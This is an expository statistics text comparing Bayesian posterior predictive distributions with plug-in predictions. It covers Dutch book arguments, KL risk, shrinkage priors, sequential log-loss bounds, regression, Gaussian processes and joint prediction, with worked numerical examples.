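A probability can serve as the price of a bet. Someone who gives tails a probability of 1/5 should be willing to buy or sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands tails. De Finetti showed that a bettor can make a sure profit from anyone whose prices break the rules of probability, using a combination of bets that philosophers call a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey had the same idea in 1926 but mentioned it only in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes. If all the prices come from one probability distribution, no Dutch book is possible, because every combination of bets has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, while a sure profit would have an expected value above zero.

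The argument extends to learning from data. Before any flips, a forecaster with a uniform prior on a coin's heads probability gives the sequence heads, heads, heads, tails a probability of $\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 1/20$. Suppose the forecaster plans to switch to the maximum-likelihood plug-in after three heads, which gives tails probability 0. A bettor who knows the plan sells the forecaster, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar on that sequence. The forecaster loses the 5 cents whatever happens. If a tail turns up in the first three flips, the ticket is worthless. If three heads come up, the forecaster now believes the ticket is worthless and will give it back for nothing.

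The same trick works against any planned departure from the posterior predictive. Let $E$ be the event that certain training labels occur, let $c$ be the forecaster's probability for the test label given $E$, and suppose the forecaster plans to announce a lower number $r$ if $E$ happens. The bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on "$E$ and the label" for $c\,P(E)$ and buys it back for $r$ if $E$ happens. To cover the buyback, the bettor also pays $r\,P(E)$ for a ticket that pays $r$ if $E$ happens. The bettor's profit is $(c-r)\,P(E)$ whether or not $E$ happens. If $r$ is higher than $c$, the bettor reverses the trades. The forecaster avoids a sure loss only if $r$ equals $c$, the posterior predictive probability.

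Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar example with three wagers and a guaranteed loss of two cents. The third wager has to come later than the other two, which makes the book diachronic, and many critics object to this. The bettor must know the forecaster's plan in advance, and a forecaster who has no plan or declines to trade loses nothing. Gallow argues that diachronic arguments for conditioning are invalid. According to *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, the same reasoning would also establish the Reflection Principle, the rule that people should defer now to the beliefs they expect to hold later. This rule has compelling counterexamples. For instance, people who expect to feel overconfident after a few drinks should not adopt that confidence beforehand. A sure loss across time is therefore not always a sign of irrationality.

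Freedman and Purves gave a version in 1969 that is closer to statistics. A master of ceremonies picks $\theta$ and generates the data, the statistician announces a predictive distribution after seeing the training data, and a gambler then bets on the test label. According to Eaton and Freedman's *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors*, if the statistician's predictions come from no prior, the gambler can arrange a positive expected profit at every $\theta$ simultaneously, but may still lose money on particular outcomes. This result requires the sets of parameter values and observations to be finite. *Coherent and Continuous Inference* (Lane and Sudderth, 1983) proved a related result for some infinite cases. If the model varies continuously with the parameter, and either the parameter space or the observation space is compact, then a coherent inference that varies continuously with the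 data must be the posterior of a proper prior.

Improper priors can fail the test. Eaton and Freedman consider normal observations with mean zero and an unknown covariance matrix, and use the Jeffreys prior, a common default. Suppose each observation is a pair of measurements and the forecaster has seen three pairs. Consider the event that the next pair's first measurement is larger in absolute value than the square root of the sum of the squares of the three first measurements seen so far. By Eaton and Freedman's formulas, the predictive distribution gives this event a probability of 29% whatever the data were, but its true probability is 18% whatever the covariance matrix is. A gambler who sells the forecaster one-dollar tickets on the event at 29 cents makes 11 cents per ticket on average. The forecaster applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the prior has infinite mass, so there is no joint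 probability distribution to condition.

The main objection to the betting argument is that coherence does not determine the prior, even if the forecaster accepts every bet. Forecasters with the uniform prior and with Haldane's prior assign different probabilities to tails after three heads (1/5 and 1/25), yet both are coherent. A forecaster who was nearly certain from the start that the coin lands tails 99% of the time, and who still expects tails after three heads, is also coherent. That forecaster avoids a sure loss but could lose money on almost every flip. Eaton and Freedman also doubt that the argument is very relevant to applied work, since few statisticians place bets when they analyse data.

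### The expected cost of any other prediction

Scores give a more informative argument, because they measure how much a departure costs. Write $\bar p(y^*)$ for the posterior predictive at a given test input after given training data, and let $q$ be any other prediction. Given the training data, the forecaster's distribution for the label is $\bar p$, so the expected log score of $q$ is

$$\mathrm{E}[-\log q(y^*)] = -\sum_{y} \bar p(y)\log q(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_{y} \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y)}_{\text{expected score of } \bar p} + \underbrace{\sum_{y} \bar p(y)\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)} .$$

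The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Any other prediction $q$ therefore has an expected log loss exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$ higher than that of $\bar p$. This holds for every training set, so it also holds on average over all of them.

John Aitchison proved the result in 1975 in terms of risk, which he defined as a method's expected KL divergence from the true distribution $p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)$. He showed that the posterior predictive has the smallest risk when averaged over the prior. The two versions are equivalent because they differ only by the expected score of a forecaster who knew $\theta$, which doesn't depend on $q$. *Improved Minimax Predictive Densities Under Kullback-Leibler Loss* (George, Liang and Xu, 2006) points out that in the normal model, the best prediction is never a plug-in prediction unless the prior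 puts all its weight on a single value. With any other prior, the best prediction lies outside the model's family, even though the true distribution belongs to it.

The expectation uses the forecaster's own prior. After three heads, someone with the uniform prior expects Haldane's prediction to have an extra log loss of $0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.96} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.04} \approx 0.18$ on the next flip. Someone with Haldane's prior expects the uniform prior's prediction to have an extra log loss of 0.11. Aitchison's theorem applies equally to both. It would settle their disagreement only if coins really came from one of the two priors, which a factory's records of its coins' biases might show. A default prior chosen for lack of knowledge has no such evidence behind it. *When Ignorance is Bliss* shows that, for a large class of such priors that includes the uniform and Jeffreys priors, using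 the posterior may lead to worse decisions. The theorem also assumes that some parameter value is true, and averaging can lose its advantage when none is.

One comparison does not depend on the prior being right. Instead of averaging, a forecaster could draw one parameter value at random from the posterior and plug it in. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike pointed out in 1978 that averaging beats this, by Jensen's inequality. The negative logarithm is a convex function, so for any label $y$

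$$-\log \mathrm{E}[\,p(y \mid \theta)\,] \le \mathrm{E}[-\log p(y \mid \theta)].$$

After three heads and a uniform prior, the averaged prediction has a log loss of 0.22 if the next flip is heads and 1.61 if it is tails. A parameter drawn at random from the posterior has an average log loss of 0.25 and 2.08, respectively. Averaging has the lower loss for both outcomes, so it is better for every coin. But this only shows that averaging beats a random choice of parameter, and most plug-in predictions use a carefully chosen estimate.

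The argument also applies to scores other than the log score. A score is strictly proper if, when labels come from $p$, the prediction $p$ has a better expected score than every other prediction. The forecaster's distribution for the test label is $\bar p$, so $\bar p$ is the unique best prediction under any strictly proper score. The scores differ only in how much they penalize departures from $\bar p$. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. Predicting $q$ instead of $\bar p$ increases the expected penalty by $\sum_y (\bar p(y) - q(y))^2$. After three heads, the plug-in prediction of 0 for tails increases it by only 0.08, compared with an infinite increase under the log score.

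If the score is not strictly proper, other predictions may have the same expected score as the posterior predictive. For example, when only the number of correct guesses counts, predicting heads with probability 4/5 scores the same as predicting it with certainty, since the guess is heads either way.

### When averaging wins at every parameter value

In some models, the Bayesian can also answer a sceptic who accepts all of this but objects to averaging the risk over a prior. The sceptic's reason is that the coin in hand has one bias, so the relevant quantity is the risk at that bias.

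Suppose $n$ observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and we want to predict the next one. The plug-in prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\bar y$, the average of the observations, and variance 1. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is $(\bar y - \theta)^2/2$. Since $\bar y$ has variance $1/n$ around $\theta$, the expected divergence, or risk, is $1/(2n)$. With a flat (improper) prior on $\theta$, the posterior predictive is also centred on $\bar y$, but its variance is $1 + 1/n$.

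Kuboki gives a formula that covers both. If the prediction is normal with mean $\bar y$ and variance $1+s$, its risk is

$$\frac12\left[\log(1+s) + \frac{1+1/n}{1+s} - 1\right].$$

Setting $s = 0$ gives the plug-in risk, $1/(2n)$. Setting $s = 1/n$ makes the last two terms cancel and leaves $\tfrac12\log(1+1/n)$. Differentiating with respect to $s$ shows that no other value gives a smaller risk. Since $\log(1+u) < u$ for every positive $u$, the flat-prior predictive has a smaller risk than the plug-in for every sample size and every $\theta$.

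| Observations $n$ | Plug-in risk $1/(2n)$ | Flat-prior risk $\tfrac12\log(1+1/n)$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3466 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0477 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00498 | 0.5% |

One method dominates another if its risk is never larger and is sometimes smaller. Aitchison proved that the flat-prior predictive dominates the plug-in for normal observations in any number of dimensions. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regerssion* (2023) calls plugging in the maximum-likelihood estimate a "malpractice" that Aitchison denounced. That seems harsh for the last row of the table, where plugging in makes the prediction half a percent worse.

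The comparison comes out the same for every $\theta$ because the problem is symmetric. Adding a constant to $\theta$ and to every observation leaves the problem essentially unchanged and shifts both predictions by the same constant, so neither method's risk depends on $\theta$. Bolik and Hofmann (2024), in *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors*, show that for such symmetries in general, under regularity conditions, every method that respects the symmetry has constant risk, and a particular prior determined by the symmetry gives the smallest worst-case risk of any method. For a normal mean, that prior is the flat one.

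Lifetimes are another case, with rescaling in place of shifting. Suppose light bulbs fail at an unknown constant rate $\theta$, so their lifetimes are exponentially distributed. Kuboki compares priors proportional to powers of $\theta$ in a family of models that includes this one, and finds that $1/\theta$, the Jeffreys prior, has the lowest risk at every $\theta$. After two observed lifetimes, the plug-in has a risk of 0.73 and the Jeffreys-prior predictive has a risk of 0.23. After five, the risks are 0.147 and 0.097. A flat prior on the rate gives 0.32 after two lifetimes, so averaging with a less suitable prior still improves on the plug-in here, but by a smaller margin.

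### Better priors in three or more dimensions

Suppose each observation is a vector of $p$ independent normal measurements, all with variance 1, and $\theta$ is the vector of their unknown means. The flat-prior predictive has risk $\tfrac p2\log(1+1/n)$, and no method has a smaller worst-case risk. No method dominates it in one dimension, but Fumiyasu Komaki proved in 2001 that another posterior predictive does in three or more. That predictive uses a prior with density proportional to $\|\theta\|^{-(p-2)}$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the distance of $\theta$ from the origin. Statisticians call this a shrinkage prior because it pulls predictions towards the origin.

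It is strange that pulling towards an arbitrary point should help wherever the true mean is. George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, review an argument that explains it. For any prior, let $m_n$ be the density that the model and the prior together assign to the average of $n$ observations. In the present setting, their formula for the difference in risk becomes

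$$\text{flat-prior risk} - \text{risk with the prior} = \mathrm{E}\log m_{n+1}(\bar y_{n+1}) - \mathrm{E}\log m_n(\bar y_n),$$

where $\bar y_n$ is the average of the first $n$ observations and the expectations are at the true $\theta$. The prior therefore beats the flat one at $\theta$ if the log density at the average tends to rise when one more observation comes in. This happens at every $\theta$ if the prior is superharmonic and not constant. A density is superharmonic if its value at any point is at least its average over any sphere centred there. An extra observation makes the average less noisy, and for such priors less noise means a higher log density on average. On a line or a plane, the only positive superharmonic functions are constants, so this route to a better prior needs at least three dimensions.

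When $\theta = 0$, the scaled distance $\sqrt n\,\|\bar y_n\|$ has the same distribution for every $n$, and the formula shows that Komaki's prior reduces the flat prior's risk by exactly $\tfrac{p-2}{2}\log(1+1/n)$. The remaining risk is $\log(1+1/n)$ whatever the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, that is a fifth of the flat prior's risk. The advantage shrinks quickly as $\theta$ moves away from the origin, and George and colleagues' plots show it falling towards zero. A forecaster can centre the prior on any other point to get the large gain there. The risk is never higher than the flat prior's, whatever the centre, but a large improvement requires a good guess about $\theta$.

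Komaki's prior is improper, but Feng Liang found proper priors whose predictive distributions also dominate the flat-prior one in five or more dimensions. *Shrinkage Priors for Bayesian Prediction* (Komaki, 2006) goes beyond the normal case and shows that some shrinkage priors asymptotically dominate the Jeffreys prior and other vague priors when the model meets certain geometric conditions.

These results are consistent with averaging, because the better method in each case is a posterior predictive. For the normal problem, George and colleagues report a stronger result by Brown, George and Xu, that every method not dominated by another is the posterior predictive for some prior, possibly an improper one. A forecaster who wants to avoid dominated predictions in this problem therefore has to average over a posterior, but still has to choose the prior.

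### Coins for which the plug-in wins

Outside such symmetric models, the posterior predictive can have a higher risk than a plug-in prediction at some parameter values. Suppose a forecaster has a uniform prior on a coin's heads probability, has seen no flips, and must predict the first two together. Averaging over the prior gives two heads a probability of $\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta = 1/3$, two tails the same probability, and each mixed order 1/6. Plugging in the prior mean of 1/2 gives each of the four sequences 1/4. If the coin is fair, the plug-in prediction is exactly right, so its risk is 0, while the posterior predictive has a risk of $\tfrac12\log\tfrac98 \approx 0.059$.

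The plug-in is better for any coin with a heads probability between about 0.29 and 0.71, and the posterior predictive is better for more biased coins. On a uniform average over all coins, the posterior predictive is better by 0.057, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$, as Aitchison's theorem implies.

This fair-coin case is a counterexample to a claim by Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, under a prior that they use in an illustration with no data. They state that if the prior covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, then for two or more coin flips and any strictly proper score, the posterior predictive has strictly lower risk than plugging in the posterior mean at every $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1. However, they correctly show that the posterior mean is not enough to determine joint predictions. For example, the probability of two tails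 in a row is $(1-m)^2 + v$, where $m$ and $v$ are the posterior mean and variance of $\theta$, and plugging in the mean leaves out $v$. This is why averaged and plug-in predictions differ here.

The proof goes wrong in moving from the average to the fixed parameter. The posterior predictive does have the best expected score when the future flips follow the forecaster's own distribution. But the proof applies this result to flips from a coin with one fixed $\theta$, which follow a different distribution. The claim also conflicts with a classical theorem in the same paper, that no method dominates a Bayesian prediction. Predicting 1/4 for each sequence is the Bayesian prediction for someone certain that the coin is fair, so no method can dominate it.

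Even after the forecaster has seen some data, the posterior predictive does not beat the plug-in for every coin. If the forecaster sees one flip of a fair coin and then predicts the next two, the plug-in has a risk of 0.118 and the posterior predictive 0.131. The posterior predictive is still better on average under the forecaster's own distribution. Polson and Zantedeschi calculate how much the forecaster expects, under that distribution, to lose by using the plug-in instead. For a coin with two heads in five flips and the Jeffreys prior, the expected loss is 0.0026 for predicting whether the next two flips will both be tails, and about 0.021 for the next four.

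A plug-in can also predict better than a posterior average when it uses information that the prior leaves out. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (Marchand and Sadeghkhani, 2018) considers two normal measurements with variance 1, whose means are known to differ by at most some amount, and predicts a new measurement with the same mean as the first. If the means differ by at most 1, plugging in the maximum-likelihood estimate that respects this limit does better than the flat-prior predictive, because the flat prior ignores the limit. If they may differ by up to 2, the flat-prior predictive does better. Averaging with a uniform prior restricted to the permitted values improves on the flat prior in both cases.

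Their calculations also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the extra width rather than from Bayes' rule itself. When one mean is known to be at least as large as the other, doubling the variance of the plug-in prediction improves it by about 8% to 44%, depending on how far apart the means are. They remark that failing to widen the prediction hurts accuracy more than using an inefficient estimate of the mean. A non-Bayesian can therefore get a good part of the gain by suitably widening a plug-in prediction.

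### Reversing the KL divergence

How much to widen depends on the loss. The log score leads to $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)$, where $p_\theta$ is the true distribution and the average is over labels that nature produces. Some statisticians also study the reversed divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)},$$

which averages over labels drawn from the prediction. It charges heavily for giving probability to labels that are nearly impossible in truth, and only lightly for neglecting labels that do occur. The best prediction under this loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales:

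$$q(y) \propto \exp\big(\mathrm{E}[\log p(y \mid \theta) \mid D]\big).$$

Exponential families include the normal, exponential and coin-flip models. In an exponential family, $\log p(y\mid\theta)$ is linear in a "natural" parameter, apart from terms that don't involve both $y$ and the parameter. Averaging the logarithm therefore replaces the natural parameter with its posterior mean, so the best prediction is a plug-in. Marchand and Sadeghkhani credit this result to Yanagimoto and Ohnishi and extend it to problems with restricted parameters.

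For a coin, the natural parameter is the logarithm of the odds. After three heads and a uniform prior, its posterior mean is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \approx 1.83$, which corresponds to a heads probability of 0.862, compared with the posterior predictive probability of 0.8. For $n$ normal observations with a flat prior, the best prediction has mean $\bar y$ and variance 1, with no widening for uncertainty about the mean. Under the squared Hellinger distance, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, the best variance is $1 + 1/(2n)$, halfway between 1 and the posterior predictive variance of $1 + 1/n$.

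The reversed divergence is a legitimate loss for some purposes, but nobody can estimate it by scoring predictions against observed labels, because it also requires the true probabilities of labels that did not occur. A forecaster judged on real outcomes with a strictly proper score has no reason to use it.

### Predicting a sequence one label at a time

A further argument does not assume that the parameter came from the prior, or even that any parameter value is true. Suppose a forecaster predicts a sequence of labels one at a time, learns each label after predicting it, and updates before the next prediction. By the product rule, the probabilities given to the labels that occurred multiply to the joint probability of the whole sequence:

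$$\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{earlier data}) = p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

The log scores therefore add up to the negative logarithm of the right-hand side, the marginal likelihood. With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads and three heads in a row, the successive predicted probabilities of heads are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Their product is 1/4, so the total log score is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

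Now suppose the model has a finite list of parameter values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ with prior weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$. The marginal likelihood is a weighted sum, and a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{k=1}^K w_k \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_k) \;\ge\; w_j \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta_j).$$

Taking negative logarithms gives, for every $j$,

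$$\text{total loss of the Bayesian} \;\le\; \text{total loss of } \theta_j + \log\frac{1}{w_j}.$$

The proof does not depend on where the labels came from, so the bound holds even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method chooses them. If the list contains a thousand values with equal weights, the total loss exceeds that of the best value in hindsight by at most $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, however many labels there are. By contrast, a forecaster who plugs in the current maximum-likelihood estimate has infinite loss if a coin lands heads and then tails, because the estimate after the first toss gives tails probability zero.

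No method can guarantee a bound smaller than $\log K$ for every list of $K$ values. Suppose each value predicts a different sequence with certainty. Any forecaster's probabilities for these $K$ sequences add to at most 1, so at least one sequence gets a probability of $1/K$ or less. If that sequence occurs, the forecaster's log loss is at least $\log K$, while the value that predicted it has zero loss.

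With a continuous parameter, each single value has a prior weight of zero, so the bound becomes useless as it stands. What counts is the prior mass of the values that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. With $d$ parameters and $n$ labels, these values typically lie within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ in each direction, so their prior mass is of order $n^{-d/2}$. The total loss then exceeds that of the maximum-likelihood value $\hat\theta$ by about

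$$\frac d2 \log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac12\log\det J + \log\frac{1}{p(\hat\theta)},$$

where $p(\hat\theta)$ is the prior density at $\hat\theta$ and $J$ is the matrix of second derivatives, at $\hat\theta$, of the average loss per label. As $n$ grows, the leading term is $(d/2)\log n$.

This version requires the number of parameters to stay fixed as $n$ grows and the prior density to be continuous and positive around $\hat\theta$. The likelihood must be smooth, and the data must give it one dominant peak that stays away from the edge of the parameter space. $J$ must also stabilize as $n$ grows without becoming singular. In regression, this last condition fails if the inputs stop varying in some direction. For a coin with 55 heads in 100 flips and a uniform prior, the formula gives 2.08 and the exact excess is 2.09, or about 0.02 per flip. If all 100 flips land heads, $\hat\theta$ is at the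 edge, and the excess is $\log 101 \approx 4.6$, about twice $\tfrac12\log 100$.

In the normal example, the risks in the table add up to totals that grow at this rate. With a flat prior, the risk after $i$ observations is $\tfrac12\log\frac{i+1}{i}$. Summing these risks from the second observation through the $n$th gives exactly $\tfrac12\log n$, because the intermediate terms cancel. The plug-in's risks add up to $\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$, which exceeds $\tfrac12\log n$ by an amount that approaches 0.29. The total expected benefit of averaging in this one-parameter model is therefore 0.29 over an endless sequence, and more than half of it comes from predicting the second observation.

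The sequential bound compares the forecaster only with values in the model. If all of them predict badly, the forecaster may also predict badly and still satisfy the bound. The bound also limits only the total excess, so with a thousand equally weighted values the entire excess of 6.9 could fall on a single label. It covers only the labels in the sequence, so it gives no guarantee for a later test point, whose input may be unlike any already seen.

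## How much the posterior predictive and the plug-in prediction differ

In a small linear regression, we can compute exactly how the gap between the two predictions depends on the test input. Labels follow $y = wx$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, the weight $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the training examples are $(1, 1.2)$ and $(2, 1.8)$.

The posterior precision, the reciprocal of the posterior variance, is the sum of 1 from the prior and $x_i^2$ from each example, which gives $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$. The posterior mean is $(1 \times 1.2 + 2 \times 1.8)/6 = 0.8$. A test label is $wx^*$ plus fresh noise, so its predictive variance is $1 + x^{*2}/6$. The MAP plug-in fixes $w$ at 0.8, so its predictive variance is 1 at every input.

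| Test input $x^*$ | Mean of both predictions | Posterior predictive variance | Plug-in variance | Expected extra loss of the plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 7 | 1 | 2.03 |

The losses are KL divergences in nats (natural-log units), computed under the forecaster's own posterior. At $x^* = 6$, the plug-in's 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 6.8, but under the forecaster's posterior the label has only a 54% chance of falling inside it. At $x^* = 1$, the label has a 93% chance of falling inside the plug-in's 95% interval for that point.

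The maximum-likelihood estimate of the weight is 0.96. The plug-in prediction with this estimate loses 0.019 nats at $x^* = 1$ and 2.49 nats at $x^* = 6$. Near the data, the choice of estimate therefore matters more than averaging over the posterior, but far from the data, averaging matters much more.

With several weights, let $r = x^{*\top} V x^* / \sigma^2$ be the ratio of parameter uncertainty to noise in the predictive variance, where $V$ is again the posterior covariance of the weights and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The expected loss from plugging in the posterior mean is

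$$\tfrac12\big[r - \log(1+r)\big],$$

which is about $r^2/4$ when $r$ is small and about $r/2$ when it is large. Under a flat prior, the average of $r$ over the training inputs is exactly the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With 10 weights and 1,000 examples, the loss at a typical training input is about 0.000025 nats. With 50 weights and 100 examples it is 0.047.

The textbook chapter *Regression* attributes the equality between the mean of the predictive distribution and the prediction at the posterior mean to symmetries in this model. It warns that the two are not equal in general.

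### When the noise variance is unknown

The example assumed a known noise variance, but the variance is rarely known in practice. Tokdar's *Prediction* derives the predictive distribution when the variance must be learned along with the weights. Let $s^2$ be the usual estimate of the noise variance from the residuals, $p$ the number of weights, $X$ the matrix with the training inputs as rows, and $h = x^{*\top}(X^\top X)^{-1}x^*$. Under a standard vague prior, the test label minus its predicted mean, divided by $s\sqrt{1+h}$, has a Student-t distribution with $n - p$ degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal, especially when $n-p$ is small.

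Tokdar also gives a formula for how often the plug-in interval contains the test label over repeated data sets, and shows that this coverage is always below the stated level. For a nominal 95% interval based on five measurements of a single quantity, the formula gives 85%. Averaging over the mean but still plugging in $s$ raises coverage only to 88%, so most of the shortfall comes from treating the noise variance as known. The plug-in interval's coverage is 93% with twenty measurements, but only 86% with twenty examples and ten weights, at an input with an average value of $h$.

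The Student-t interval contains the label exactly 95% of the time, whatever the true weights and noise variance are. Posterior averaging usually provides a weaker guarantee. Tokdar notes that such exact corrections are not generally available for non-normal models.

### Gaussian processes

Linear regression puts a prior on weights. A Gaussian process puts one directly on the unknown function $f$, by declaring that the values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The modeller chooses a mean function, often zero, and a covariance function $k(x, x')$ that determines how closely the values at two inputs go together. The running example in *Regression* is the squared exponential,

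$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 |x - x'|^2\big),$$

under which nearby inputs have almost equal function values and distant ones are almost unrelated.

Prediction again has an exact solution. Let $K$ hold the covariances between the training inputs, $k_*$ the covariances between the training inputs and $x^*$, and $y$ the training labels. The posterior predictive for a test label is Gaussian with

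$$\text{mean } k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance } \sigma^2 + k(x^*,x^*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

Choosing $k(x,x') = xx'$ reproduces the regression above, because a straight line through the origin with a Gaussian slope is a Gaussian process. With the same two examples and the same noise, the squared exponential kernel gives a mean of 0.84 and a variance of 1.45 at $x^* = 1$. At $x^* = 6$ it gives a mean of practically 0 and a variance of 2, whereas the linear model gave a mean of 4.8 and a variance of 7.

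Both answers are correct posterior predictives. The linear prior makes the labels at 1 and 2 informative about the label at 6, but the squared exponential prior does not, so its prediction there returns to the prior. As $x^*$ moves away, the predictive variance grows without limit in the linear model but levels off at the noise variance plus the prior variance of $f$ under the squared exponential prior. Plugging in the posterior mean function, with only the noise around it, loses 0.039 nats at $x^* = 1$ and 0.15 at $x^* = 6$. At the distant input, the choice of prior matters far more than whether one averages or plugs in.

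### Fitted hyperparameters

A covariance function usually has adjustable settings, such as the distance over which $f$ changes appreciably. Settings of the prior are called hyperparameters. A fully Bayesian forecaster gives them a prior too and averages over them. A common shortcut, known as empirical Bayes, picks the values $\hat\eta$ that maximise the marginal likelihood of the training labels, and then averages over $\theta$ alone:

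$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D, \hat\eta)\, d\theta .$$

This is a partial plug-in, which accounts for uncertainty about $\theta$ but ignores uncertainty about $\eta$. Some work on neural networks takes the same shortcut. In one experiment, *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) trains a network and then chooses the prior precision once, by maximising the marginal likelihood.

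If the forecaster in the two-example regression fits the prior variance of $w$ by maximizing the marginal likelihood, instead of fixing it at 1, the estimate is 0.72. The predictive variance at $x^* = 6$ then falls only from 7 to 6.6. But if the two labels had been 0.4 and 0.3, which are smaller than noise alone would typically produce, the fitted prior variance would be 0. The forecaster would then be certain that $w = 0$ and predict with a variance of 1 at every input, which is as overconfident as a plug-in prediction. With the prior variance fixed at 1, the predictive variance at $x^* = 6$ would still be 7. If the weights were drawn from the original prior, the fitted variance would be 0 in 32% of data sets.

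Empirical Bayes works better when many parameters share a hyperparameter. If 500 hospitals each have their own success rate, the spread of those rates can be estimated fairly precisely, and treating it as known has little effect on the predictions. With three hospitals, the estimated spread can easily be zero, and the forecast for a fourth hospital will then be much too narrow.

### Class probabilities

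When the label is a class, averaging over the posterior usually makes confident probabilities less extreme. In logistic regression, the probability of a label is a function of its log odds, which are a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the log odds at some test input are equally likely to be 1 or 7. Plugging in their mean, 4, gives a probability of 0.982. Averaging the probabilities for 1 and 7, which are 0.731 and 0.999, gives 0.865.

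This happens for every posterior that is symmetric about positive log odds $\mu$. Pairing the values $\mu + t$ and $\mu - t$, which are equally likely, gives an average probability of

$$\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac{\sinh\mu}{\cosh\mu + \cosh t}.$$

At $t = 0$ this is the plug-in probability. It falls towards 1/2 as $t$ grows, but never reaches it. The more probable class therefore stays the same, so averaging does not change the number of correct classifications. It does change the log score, and also decisions in which one mistake is worse than the other.

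A skewed posterior can instead move the posterior predictive probability further from 0.5 than the plug-in prediction. If the log odds are 0.5 with probability 0.9 and $-3.5$ with probability 0.1, plugging in the mean log odds gives a predicted probability of 0.525, and averaging the two predicted probabilities by their weights gives 0.563.

For a single coin flip, plugging in the posterior mean matched the posterior predictive exactly. Such a match is harder when the prediction depends on inputs, because one set of weights has to give the right probability at every input. Suppose a logistic regression has no intercept and a single weight, whose posterior is Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance 1/6, as above. As $x^*$ increases, the averaged probability approaches 0.975, the posterior probability that the weight is positive. No single weight gives a curve with that limit, and the plug-in probability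 approaches 1.

### Several labels at once

If a forecaster predicts a coin's labels one at a time, the predictions don't show whether 4/5 is the known probability of heads or an average over many possible values. Joint prediction, which gives one distribution for several labels, distinguishes the two cases. With a uniform prior and three heads observed, the probability that the next $k$ labels are all tails is $\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^k\, 4\theta^3\, d\theta = 1/\binom{k+4}{4}$.

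| Tails in a row | Plug-in at the posterior mean | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/25 | 1/15 |
| 4 | 1/625 | 1/70 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 1/1001 |

Each tail is evidence that the coin favours tails, which the plug-in prediction does not account for. The posterior predictive does, so its forecasts of totals are also wider. For 100 further flips, both methods give a mean of 80 heads, but the standard deviation is 4 for the plug-in prediction and about 17 for the posterior predictive.

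The difference can be serious in safety calculations. Polson and Zantedeschi consider components with a mean failure rate of 0.1. If the rate is known to be 0.1, the probability that four components all fail is 0.0001. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the probability is about 0.00065, more than six times higher. Their formula shows that, with a mean of 0.1, the probability of four joint failures can be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. It is 0.1 when the components either all fail or all survive. Determining the whole posterior requires the probabilities of runs of failures of every length.

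In regression, the prediction errors for different test labels are correlated because the labels depend on the same uncertain weight. In the two-example regression, the labels at $x^* = 6$ and $x^* = 7$ have a correlation of 0.87. If the first were 5 units above its predicted mean, the forecaster would raise the prediction for the second by 5 units.

It is possible to get every single prediction right and still lose a lot by treating the labels as independent. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, calculate this loss for the normal model. For $k$ labels that share one unknown mean it is

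$$\tfrac12\big[k\log(1+r) - \log(1+kr)\big],$$

with $r$ again the ratio of parameter uncertainty to noise. Take ten labels at $x^* = 1$ in the two-example regression, where $r = 1/6$. Ignoring their dependence costs 0.28 nats. The plug-in also makes each single prediction slightly too narrow, which costs another 0.06. More than four fifths of its total loss of 0.34 is therefore invisible to anyone who scores the labels separately.

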